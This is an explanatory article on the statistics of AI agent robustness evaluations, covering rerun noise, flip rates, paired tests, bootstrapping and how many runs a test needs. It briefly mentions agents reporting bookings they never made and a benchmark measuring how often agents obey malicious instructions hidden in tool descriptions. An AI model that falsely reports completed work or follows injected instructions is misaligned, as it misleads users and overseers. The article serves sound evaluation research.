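# Separating perturbation effects from run-to-run randomness in agent evaluations

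## What a clean-versus-perturbed comparison measures

A robustness test measures how much worse an AI agent performs when evaluators alter its tasks. They run the agent on the original tasks and on the altered versions, then report the drop in success rate as the effect of the alteration. But most agents can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next even when nothing has changed, so part of the reported drop, and occasionally all of it, can be due to chance.

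### Agents, runs and perturbations

An agent is a language model and the program around it, called the harness, which together use tools to work on a task in several steps. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a cycle in which the harness collects an observation and any relevant memory, the model proposes an action, the harness checks the action and carries it out, and the result feeds into the next step. An agent evaluation tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model in another harness is a different agent.

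Suppose a user asks a flight-booking agent for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. The model calls a search tool, picks a flight from the results, calls a booking tool with the passenger's details and tells the user that the seat is reserved. One complete attempt is a run, and the record of its steps is the trajectory. A grader, usually code but sometimes another model, decides whether the run succeeded. It should check the airline's database for the reservation, because the agent can report a booking it never made.

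Suppose an evaluator makes the search tool time out on the first call and work normally afterwards. The agent can still complete the task by searching again. This is a perturbation, a deliberate change to a task's prompt, tools, data or environment that leaves the task solvable. If the task weren't solvable, a failure might show only that the change had made it impossible. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires solvability. Its edits remove, add or falsify information in one place (the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions), and a second language model then checks that the goal is unchanged and that some path to success remains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides perturbations into faults such as timeouts, changes in the environment such as reordered data fields,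 and rewordings of the prompt.

The clean arm of the test uses the ordinary tasks, and the perturbed arm uses the altered ones. The robustness gap is the clean success rate minus the perturbed success rate, averaged over tasks. If the agent completes 70% of the clean tasks and 60% of the perturbed ones, the gap is 10 percentage points.

Some evaluators prefer a ratio. Rabanser and colleagues divide perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy and cap the result at 1. If the perturbation has no effect on an agent, chance still puts perturbed accuracy above clean accuracy about as often as below it. The cap lowers ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the score averages slightly under 1.

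### One run is one draw

If the booking agent runs the Lisbon task a thousand times, with a fresh copy of the airline's database each time, and books the right flight in 600 of those runs, its success probability on that task is 0.6. This probability is called p in the clean arm and q in the perturbed arm. The true effect of the timeout on this task is p − q.

We can't observe p or q directly. A single run either succeeds or fails, and either result is compatible with almost any underlying probability. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) therefore call one outcome per task a high-variance estimate. The probability also differs from task to task, and a benchmark score averages over all the tasks. One run can be very misleading. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

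The smallest useful example has one task and two runs. Suppose the timeout has no effect, so p = q = 0.6, and the two runs are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each of the four possible results.

| | Perturbed run succeeds | Perturbed run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 36% | 24% |
| Clean run fails | 24% | 16% |

A clean success is followed by a perturbed failure 24% of the time, even though the timeout causes none of these failures. In a hundred such tasks, an evaluator would expect to see 24 of these cases. Each would look exactly like damage from the timeout, with the search tool failing early in the trajectory and the booking going wrong later.

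Because Xu and colleagues hold the harness and the grader fixed, they attribute any difference within a clean-perturbed pair to the perturbed element. They then examine all 30 cases in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on the clean task and failed on the perturbed one. Fixing everything else makes the perturbation the only designed difference between the runs, but both runs still vary randomly. The trajectories may still show that the perturbation caused a failure, for instance when an agent visibly copies a falsified figure into its answer. But the existence of 30 such pairs is very little evidence without knowing how many pairs of runs under identical conditions would have split the same way.

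A flip is a task whose outcome differs between two runs, in either direction. In the example, the two runs disagree 24% + 24% = 48% of the time. The rerun floor is the share of tasks that flip between two runs under identical conditions. For a single task with success probability p, it equals 2p(1−p), which is highest, at 50%, when p is one half and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

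Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out how a real effect changes the number of flips. They study clinical agents and ask whether an action, such as escalating a patient to intensive care, changes when only the patient's demographic description does, but the algebra holds for any yes-or-no outcome. With one run per arm,

expected flip rate = average of the two arms' rerun floors + (p − q)².

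The effect enters the expected flip rate as a square, so moderate effects barely change it. If the timeout lowers the booking agent's success rate from 0.6 to 0.5, the expected flip rate rises only from 48% to 50%. The flip rate can even fall. A perturbation that cuts success from 0.4 to 0.2 produces flips 44% of the time, compared with 48% for two clean runs, because an agent that mostly fails has fairly consistent results. The damage is visible in the direction of the flips, with 32% of pairs going from success to failure and only 12% going the other way. The flip rate, whether high or no higher than the floor, is therefore poor evidence of whether a perturbation is harmful.

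### Did the average fall, or did different tasks succeed?

Reports of robustness tests often conflate whether the agent succeeds less often overall with whether it succeeds on the same tasks. An invented example with ten tasks, each run once per arm, shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
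| Clean | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Perturbed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

The agent completes six tasks in each arm, so the robustness gap is zero, yet six of the ten tasks flipped, with losses on tasks 4 to 6 and gains on tasks 7 to 9. The gap counts losses minus gains, while the flip rate counts losses plus gains. The flip rate is therefore at least the size of the gap, but the gap places no other limit on it. With six successes in each arm, as many as eight tasks could have flipped without changing the average.

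Whether six flips is a lot depends on the rerun floor, which can't be inferred from the average score. An agent that always completes six of the tasks and never completes the other four scores 60% with no flips between reruns. An agent with a 0.6 chance of success on every task also averages 60%, but two identical passes over the ten tasks would produce six or more flips about a third of the time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate, so they score consistency separately from robustness. Some real agents are close to the first pattern. In five repeats of a 50-task test of computer use, *cua-speedrun* (2026) records full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so a flip in that setting would deserve attention.

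Flips that cancel also occur in real data, and not only from chance. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 function-calling tasks, which require correct calls to a set of tools, under four rewordings that left the request unchanged. They ran each task five times per rewording. The smallest model's successes differed by only 4 out of 750 between a rewording that put neutral labels around the request and one that added a closing instruction to answer through the tool interface. The spread they report for that comparison implies that 26 outcomes differed, 15 in one direction and 11 in the other. Since the five runs are nearly identical, these probably come from five or six tasks. When the same model repeated the tasks ten times with no rewording, only one of the 150 tasks ever changed its outcome. The rewordings therefore changed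 which tasks succeeded but had little effect on the average.

Similarly, in *AutoOnboarder* (2026), the variance of the average score understates how many cases change outcome between repeats. An agent's behaviour can also change between repeats even when the outcome stays the same. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran tasks in which a clinical agent files orders for tests and medicines. They found many groups of runs with identical setups that were all marked as failing even though the agent had filed materially different orders.

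Someone choosing an agent for a call centre mostly needs the average result across tasks, but a developer who wants to know which requests a new prompt has broken needs results for each task. For the developer, one run per task in each condition is close to useless unless outcomes very rarely change between identical runs.

### Where the randomness enters

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) both sort the sources of variation by the part of the system where they arise. Together with Anthropic's account of how evaluations work, they give six places to look for these sources.

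- The model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can lead to different text.
- The server that runs the model groups requests into batches and may route them to different hardware, and the resulting small numerical differences can change which token comes next.
- Tools and the environment return different results at different moments, as when a fare changes, a web page updates or a service slows down.
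- In conversational tests a second language model often plays the user, and it phrases its replies differently from run to run.
- The harness applies timeouts, retries and parsing rules, so a slow response can send one run down a path that another never takes.
- The grader may itself be a language model, which can pass a trajectory on one reading and fail it on the next.

A seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, controls at most the first of these on a typical commercial service. It cannot stop a web page or a fare from changing between runs.

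Small differences at any of these points grow because an agent acts on its own earlier output. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token changes a search query, the new query returns different results, and every later decision builds on those results. In the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, repeated runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different solution strategies.

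Evaluators can separate some sources of randomness by experiment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, repeated entire runs with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent, and separately had the grading model judge the same finished trajectories three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of about one percentage point in both checks. When a perturbation study uses a model as grader, the measured gap between clean and perturbed runs therefore contains noise even if the agent behaves identically in both.

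### What would a harmless perturbation score?

Interpreting any reported robustness gap requires knowing how large a gap the same procedure would produce if the perturbation had no effect.

For ten tasks with p = q = 0.6 and one run per arm, the binomial distribution implies that the perturbed arm will score at least 20 points below the clean arm about a quarter of the time. More tasks and more runs reduce that probability, at a rate that depends on the variance within each task. The calculation also has to include whatever the evaluators do after the runs finish. If they test twelve kinds of perturbation and emphasize the worst result, the proper comparison is with the worst result from twelve harmless perturbations, which will look worse than the result from a single harmless one.

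The direct way to find out is to run a harmless control. *Instability Floors*, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, includes such controls in its protocol. One arm repeats the original input exactly, and another varies an attribute that should be irrelevant. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a planned experiment on the same principle, with 50 perturbed and 50 clean runs of each task. If an agent is robust, its instability under perturbation should be only slightly greater than the variation among its clean runs.

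Removing a component from an agent system can accidentally serve as a control for run-to-run randomness. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a chain of language-model agents that ranks candidate diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Its developers removed later agents from the chain one at a time and reran it on 624 patients. Those agents act only after the ranking is complete, so removing them could not affect it. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first still changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, because each rerun sampled the ranking afresh. In one comparison, the outcome changed for 57 patients. If the developers had removed a component that could affect the ranking, the same differences would easily have been mistaken for a small contribution from that component.

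*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) deliberately includes this control, though for multiple-choice questions instead of agent tasks. Researchers have long known that reordering the options can change a model's answer. Ok and colleagues asked three commercial models the same questions with the options in four different orders, and repeated the first order once. For one model, 34% of the questions received more than one answer across the four orders. This figure can exaggerate the model's sensitivity to order, because four calls have more chances to disagree than two. The fair comparison is between two calls with different orders and two calls with the same order.

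| Model | Same order asked twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering changed answers detectably more often than asking again only for gpt-6-luna, where the excess was about 4 points out of 21. Order could still have a modest effect on the other two models that these figures don't reveal, because the squared term above makes disagreement rates respond weakly to small shifts in probability. The measurements do rule out attributing the whole 34%, or the whole 21%, to reordering.

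## The statistics of a paired comparison with random outcomes

Even a harmless perturbation usually produces some gap by chance, and evaluators can calculate how large that gap tends to be.

Software testers faced a version of this problem before evaluators of language models did. In metamorphic testing, a tester who doesn't know a program's correct output changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same, then compares the two results. Yoo's *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* gives the example of a sine function, which should return the same value for x and x + 2π. If the program's output is random, the two results can differ even when the program is correct. Yoo credits Guderlei and Mayer with the remedy, statistical metamorphic testing (2007), in which the tester runs the program many times on each input and applies a hypothesis test to the two sets of outputs.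 *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that tests of language models still often rely on a single run or a handful.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the corresponding statistics for language-model benchmarks with many questions. Its formulas compare two models, but they also apply to the clean and perturbed arms of one agent.

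### How far the gap moves by chance

Suppose an evaluator has N tasks and runs the agent K times on each task in each arm. On one task, the clean success rate over K independent runs has variance p(1−p)/K, and the perturbed rate has variance q(1−q)/K. The variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two. The robustness gap is the average of N such differences, which divides the variance by N again:

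variance of the gap = average of [p(1−p) + q(1−q)] / (N × K).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. The within-task variance, v, is the average of p(1−p) over tasks. It is half the rerun floor, so it can't exceed 0.25.

With 100 tasks, one run per arm and v = 0.1 in both arms, the variance is 0.2/100 = 0.002 and the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. Five runs per arm reduce the standard error to 2.0 points. With single runs, a harmless perturbation would therefore produce a gap of more than 9 points in either direction about one time in twenty, and with five runs it would produce a gap of more than 4 points equally often.

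An accidental control in a security study gives a rough check on the formula. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed the tools in 203 test cases and measured how often an agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's description. Two of the renamed versions were identical, byte for byte. With three runs per case, one appeared to lower GPT-5-mini's rate of obeying by 0.99 points and the other by 3.12. If v was about 0.1, the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference between two such arms, so chance could easily produce the observed difference of 2.1 points.

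So far the claim concerns only the tasks in the test. Evaluators usually want to say something about tasks they haven't tried, and a different sample of tasks might have been more or less vulnerable to the perturbation. That adds a term:

variance for new tasks = variance of (p − q) across tasks / N + average of [p(1−p) + q(1−q)] / (N × K).

K appears only in the second term, so repeats can't reduce the first. Suppose the search-tool timeout lowers the success probability by 0.5 on a fifth of the tasks and has no effect on the others. The average effect is 10 points and the variance of the effects is 0.04. With 100 tasks and v = 0.1 in both arms, the standard errors are as follows.

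| Runs per task and arm | For these 100 tasks | For new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 points |

Miller splits the variance of a single model's score in the same way, into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the randomness of the answers. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering more times can't cut it by more than two thirds.

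Evaluators can estimate the new-task error even from single runs by taking the difference between the clean and perturbed rates on each task, computing the sample variance of those differences and dividing by N. This works because the spread of the differences includes both the real variation in effects and the run-to-run noise. Estimating the noise separately requires repeated runs. With K runs, the observed rate times one minus the observed rate, multiplied by K/(K−1), is an unbiased estimate of p(1−p). With one run, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, so the rate times one minus the rate is always zero. An evaluator with single runs can put an error bar on the gap but can't tell how much more runs would shrink that error bar.

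Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, even though this takes less compute than repeating runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single pass is as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer helps. Miller prefers reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model, but that works only if the model answers without reasoning first, so it can't be used for agents.

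### What pairing removes

Pairing means comparing the two arms task by task. If the evaluator instead ran the clean arm on one random sample of 100 tasks and the perturbed arm on another, one sample might contain easier tasks, and that difference in difficulty would affect the measured gap.

Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on average and the perturbation does nothing. The variance of a single outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If v = 0.1, the other 0.14 comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

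| | One run per arm | Five runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm | 6.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Same tasks in both arms | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |

Without pairing, the extra runs achieve little, because most of the error comes from task difficulty.

Pairing lowers the variance by twice the covariance between the two arms' success probabilities, divided by N. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, calls this a "free" reduction and reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in the question scores of different frontier models. One agent's scores in two arms should correlate at least as strongly as those of two different models. In the example above, the perturbation changes nothing, yet single clean and perturbed outcomes have a correlation of only 0.14/0.24 = 0.58, because run-to-run noise is independent between the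 arms and doesn't cancel. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, acknowledges this limit in its own paired comparisons of model variants, where pairing controls which task the variants attempt but each result is still one run.

### The flip identity

Flips can reveal gains and losses that cancel in the gap, but only after evaluators subtract the flips that reruns would have produced anyway.

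On one task, a clean run and a perturbed run disagree with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p), which equals p + q − 2pq. Two clean runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), and two perturbed runs with probability 2q(1−q). The average of these two rerun floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the disagreement between arms leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p−q)². Averaging over tasks gives the flip identity:

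disagreement between arms − average rerun disagreement of the two arms = average of (p−q)².

This extends Bellibatlu and colleagues' formula for the flip rate to a whole benchmark. Squaring the effects stops gains from cancelling losses. If a perturbation raises the success probability by 0.3 on half the tasks and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average gap is zero, but the arms disagree 9 percentage points more often than reruns do. The average of the squares equals the square of the average effect plus the variance of the effects, so evaluators who measure it can recover the term in the new-task formula that repeats can't reduce.

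The invented results below cover ten tasks with five runs per arm. The last two rows show the first run in each arm, which is all that a single-run test would have recorded.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean successes out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Perturbed successes out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
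| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First clean run | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| First perturbed run | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

The agent succeeds in 70% of clean runs and 50% of perturbed ones, a gap of 20 points. Each task has 25 pairs of one clean run and one perturbed run, and ten pairs of runs within each arm. Over the ten tasks, 32% of the pairs across arms disagree, compared with 20% of the clean pairs and 34% of the perturbed pairs. The two within-arm rates average 27%, which is the floor set by run-to-run randomness, so the disagreement across arms exceeds the floor by 5 points. The square of the 20-point gap accounts for about 4 of those points, which leaves little sign that the effect varies much from task to task.

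An evaluator who had rerun only the clean arm would have subtracted 20% from 32% and reported an excess of 12 points, most of which comes from perturbed runs being less predictable than clean ones. Using only the clean floor can also understate the excess. In the earlier example of a fall from 0.4 to 0.2, subtracting the clean floor of 48% from the 44% disagreement gives an excess of −4 points. The perturbed floor is 32%, so the average floor is 40% and the correct excess is 4 points, or 0.2². Applying the identity therefore requires reruns in both arms.

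Even then, the floors are estimates. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that 221 of 4,116 model-question pairs (5.37%) changed outcome between two passes, and notes that this is a single sample of the difference between two runs. The rate also varied widely between models, so a floor measured on one agent is a poor estimate of another's.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the quantity in the identity is half the squared energy distance, a general measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The comparison therefore also works for richer outputs, given some way to measure how much two outputs differ. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) represents sampled responses as numerical vectors and tests whether a perturbation has shifted their whole distribution. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) ran a data-analysis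 agent five times per dataset under each perturbation and had a language model score how similar the resulting analyses were. Runs under the same perturbation disagreed with one another as well as with the unperturbed runs, so the perturbations had not steered the agent towards one coherent alternative analysis. The paper also reports absolute changes in similarity, since increases and decreases can cancel in the average.

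Some evaluators use paraphrases as the baseline instead of identical reruns. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed, and their test could not distinguish the difference from chance. Paraphrasing is a stricter baseline than rerunning the same prompt because it also includes the model's sensitivity to wording. Evaluators can use it to test whether changing the gender matters more than other edits do. To test whether an edit has any effect at all, they need identical reruns, which Yang and colleagues ran as a supplementary check on another dataset. They also found that flip rates were far less sensitive than measures based on the model's probability for each answer. Models don't output a probability that an agent will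 succeed at a task, so evaluators have to estimate it by repeating runs.

### Three tests on the same results

McNemar's test is used to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. In the first runs in the table, tasks 4, 5, 6 and 8 went from success to failure, and task 7 went from failure to success. A loss has probability p(1−q) and a gain has probability q(1−p). If the perturbation has no effect, p = q, and losses and gains are equally likely on every task, however hard it is. Four losses among five flips are then like four heads in five tosses of a fair coin. The chance of four or more heads is 6/32, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.375. The 30-point gap on ten single-run tasks is therefore consistent with a harmless perturbation.

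That is the exact form of the test. The common approximation divides the squared difference between losses and gains by the number of flips. Here it gives 9/5 = 1.8 and a p-value of 0.18, but it is unreliable with so few flips.

McNemar's test gives a valid p-value even when outcomes are random, because run-to-run noise produces losses and gains equally often and the test allows for this. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) objects that the test treats each outcome as fixed and so doesn't quantify how much a repeated run would differ. The second half of this objection is right, because nobody can measure the agent's variability from a single pair of runs. Using single runs also reduces the test's power, which is its ability to detect a real effect. The test becomes meaningless if evaluators keep only the tasks whose clean run succeeded, since no gains can then occur.

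The sign-flip permutation test can use all five runs. If the perturbation has no effect on a task, the labels "clean" and "perturbed" are interchangeable, so a difference of +4 was as likely as −4. The evaluator computes the total difference, which is 10 here, and then recomputes it for every combination of plus and minus signs. Five tasks have a nonzero difference, which gives 32 combinations. Only two of them, all plus and all minus, reach a total as far from zero as 10, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With one run per arm the procedure reduces to the exact McNemar test, so the repeats lowered the p-value from 0.375 to 0.0625. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of agents' memory, applies exact McNemar tests to single binary outcomes and a paired permutation test to each case's average when a baseline has five seeds.

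On larger benchmarks there are too many combinations to list, so evaluators sample several thousand at random. Very small benchmarks limit how low the p-value can go. With five nonzero differences, it cannot fall below 0.0625.

Bootstrapping by task gives a range for the size of the gap, which neither test does. The evaluator draws ten tasks at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each task's clean and perturbed results stay paired. The evaluator computes the gap in this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. For the table, that range is roughly 6 to 36 points.

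The bootstrap range excludes zero, but the sign-flip test did not reject the hypothesis of no effect. With ten tasks, the sign-flip result is more trustworthy because the test is exact for any number of tasks. The bootstrap draws only on the effects seen in these ten tasks, so it tends to understate how much the effects in another ten might differ. Its range applies to new tasks because it resamples tasks. For a claim about these ten tasks alone, the evaluator would keep every task and resample the runs within each one.

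McNemar's test and the sign-flip test on differences both test for a shift in one direction, so neither will detect a perturbation that causes equally many losses and gains. The excess in the flip identity will detect it, but judging whether that excess is due to chance requires randomly relabelling the runs within each task.

### Repeats and related tasks are not extra tasks

Five runs of 100 tasks give 500 outcomes per arm, but they still cover only 100 tasks. Miller warns against treating such outcomes as independent when analysing a single score. In the earlier example, with 60% average success and v = 0.1, the standard error of the clean score as an estimate for new tasks is 4.0 points. Treating the 500 outcomes as independent would incorrectly give 2.2 points.

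Treating repeated runs as separate tasks does less damage to a paired gap, because pairing has already removed task difficulty and tasks now differ only in the perturbation's effect. For the timeout that hurts a fifth of the tasks, treating the 500 pairs of runs as separate tasks gives an error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 2.8. If the perturbation has no effect on any task, the effect doesn't vary and the pooled error is correct. The usual advice is to average the repeats within each task and analyse the averages, which needs no extra runs and is safe in both cases.

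Tasks can also be related to one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on single scores using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they were drawn from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, because an agent that solves one variant usually solves the rest.

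Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. For tasks in groups of m, with correlation ρ between scores in the same group, it is 1 + (m−1)ρ. In GSM-Symbolic, ρ is about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ is only about 0.04, but large groups still increase the variance noticeably. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller's clustered standard errors, which add up the correlations within each group, were three times the ordinary ones on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another.

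For a robustness gap, the relevant correlation is between the perturbation's effects on related tasks. Pairing cancels the tasks' shared difficulty but not their shared vulnerability to the perturbation. If a timeout breaks every booking task that uses the same search tool, ten such tasks provide little more evidence than one about how timeouts affect other tools. Task-by-task tests are still valid for checking whether the perturbation affected the tested tasks, provided the runs are independent, but they understate the uncertainty when evaluators generalize to new kinds of task.

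The remedy is to treat each group of runs as one unit, and Karamchandani and colleagues group runs at the level where they applied the change. Another of their benchmarks has 36 attack tools, each appearing in five tasks with three runs per task. They gave neutral names to the 32 tools with names that suggested a threat and kept the other four names. Neutral names raised the attack success rate on GPT-5-mini by 11.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 19.1. Treating all 540 runs in each arm as independent would have made the interval about 12 points wide instead of 15.

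The sign-flip test adapts in the same way. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, sorts its tasks into 14 families and flips the signs of a whole family together, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. In its comparison of Gemini-3.6-Flash with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, only 24 combinations gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, a p-value of 0.0015. Grouping tasks into families can change the p-value substantially. If tasks 3 to 6 in the table above are variants of one booking task, only two units have a nonzero difference, the family with a total of 9 and task 8 with 1. Two of the four sign combinations are then as extreme as the observed result, and the p-value rises from 0.0625 to 0.5.

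Resampling whole groups works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's trials on 40 SWE-bench tasks, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other agents' published results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to 94% or 95%. For a robustness gap, this would require earlier results from both arms, which are much rarer than ordinary benchmark scores.

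Results are similarly dependent when several agents attempt the same tasks. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* handles this by adding up each task's results over all agents and applying a sign test to the tasks.

A disturbance can also affect a whole pass through the benchmark. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) ran each of its agent configurations three times on the same 200 cases. For one configuration, the average scores of the three passes ranged from 0.245 to 0.636. Independent noise can't explain that range, because with 200 cases it would typically move a pass's average by at most 0.035. Something must have affected many cases in the same pass. Adding tasks doesn't reduce this kind of error, and the variance formula, which assumes independent runs, then greatly underestimates the variance. The paper therefore compares the three pass averages on each side in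 addition to running its case-by-case tests, but notes that three per side give little statistical power.

With only two passes, a bad period on the service during one of them looks the same as a higher flip rate on every question, as *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* points out. If the bad period coincides with the perturbed arm, it also looks like damage from the perturbation. Evaluators can guard against this by mixing the two arms in time. Karamchandani and colleagues did so in one of their benchmarks by randomizing the order of the arms within each repeat.

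### Small benchmarks

Miller calculates confidence intervals as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent outcomes are approximately normally distributed. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept intervals based on the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred, which include most agent benchmarks.

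In a study of 80,000 simulated benchmarks with known success rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, normal intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. In simulated comparisons of two models on the same questions, the setting closest to a robustness test, every non-Bayesian interval tested was much too narrow at small sizes. Clustered standard errors didn't fix the problem for grouped questions.

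The failure is clearest when none of the tasks flips. With 20 such tasks, every difference is zero, so the standard error is zero and both the normal and bootstrap intervals for the gap run from zero to zero. But seeing no flips in 20 tasks is still compatible with a flip rate of 10%.

For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses the variance at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 0 flips out of 20, the Wilson interval for the flip rate runs from 0 to 16%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model whose unknowns are the two success rates and the correlation between the arms. They draw 10,000 combinations of these from the prior, weight each by how well it predicts the observed results, and compute the interval for the difference from the weighted draws. A simpler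 version treats the two arms as independent. For the first runs in the table, where the clean arm succeeded 7 times out of 10 and the perturbed arm 4 times out of 10, it gives a 90% probability that the clean success rate is higher.

These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because the main ones draw the true success rates from the same prior that the intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal intervals. A bigger limitation for agent tests is that their paired model takes only one outcome per question from each side. Repeated runs would need another layer to model each task's success probability. Without that layer, the sign-flip test on per-task averages is the easier choice for a small benchmark with repeats, since it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

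## How many tasks and runs a robustness test needs

Evaluators can also use the variance formula before a test to calculate how many runs they need to detect a gap of a given size.

### The planning rule

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed set of N tasks with within-task variance v in each arm. The number of runs per task in each arm is

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2v / (N × gap²).

The gap is the smallest true difference the evaluator wants to detect, written as a fraction, so 5 percentage points is 0.05. The term 2v is the combined run-to-run noise of the two arms. If v differs between the arms, the sum of the two values replaces 2v.

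The two numbers in brackets set the error rates. At the 5% level, a measured gap is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would miss it, because chance lowers the measured gap as often as it raises it. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of tests detect it, and this percentage is the test's power. The true gap must therefore be 2.8 standard errors for 80% power, and solving the standard-error formula for K gives the rule.

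The rule can be checked against Bjarnason and colleagues' table of required runs for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. They treat each pass through the benchmark as one measurement, and the median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. On a fixed task set, this standard deviation equals √(v/N), so v = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125. The rule then gives 8.8 runs per arm for a 2-point gap and 35.3 for a 1-point gap, which round up to the 9 and 36 in their table. The next table applies the same v to smaller benchmarks.

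| Tasks | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 29 | 177 | 706 |
| 50 | 4 | 15 | 89 | 353 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 177 |
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 36 |

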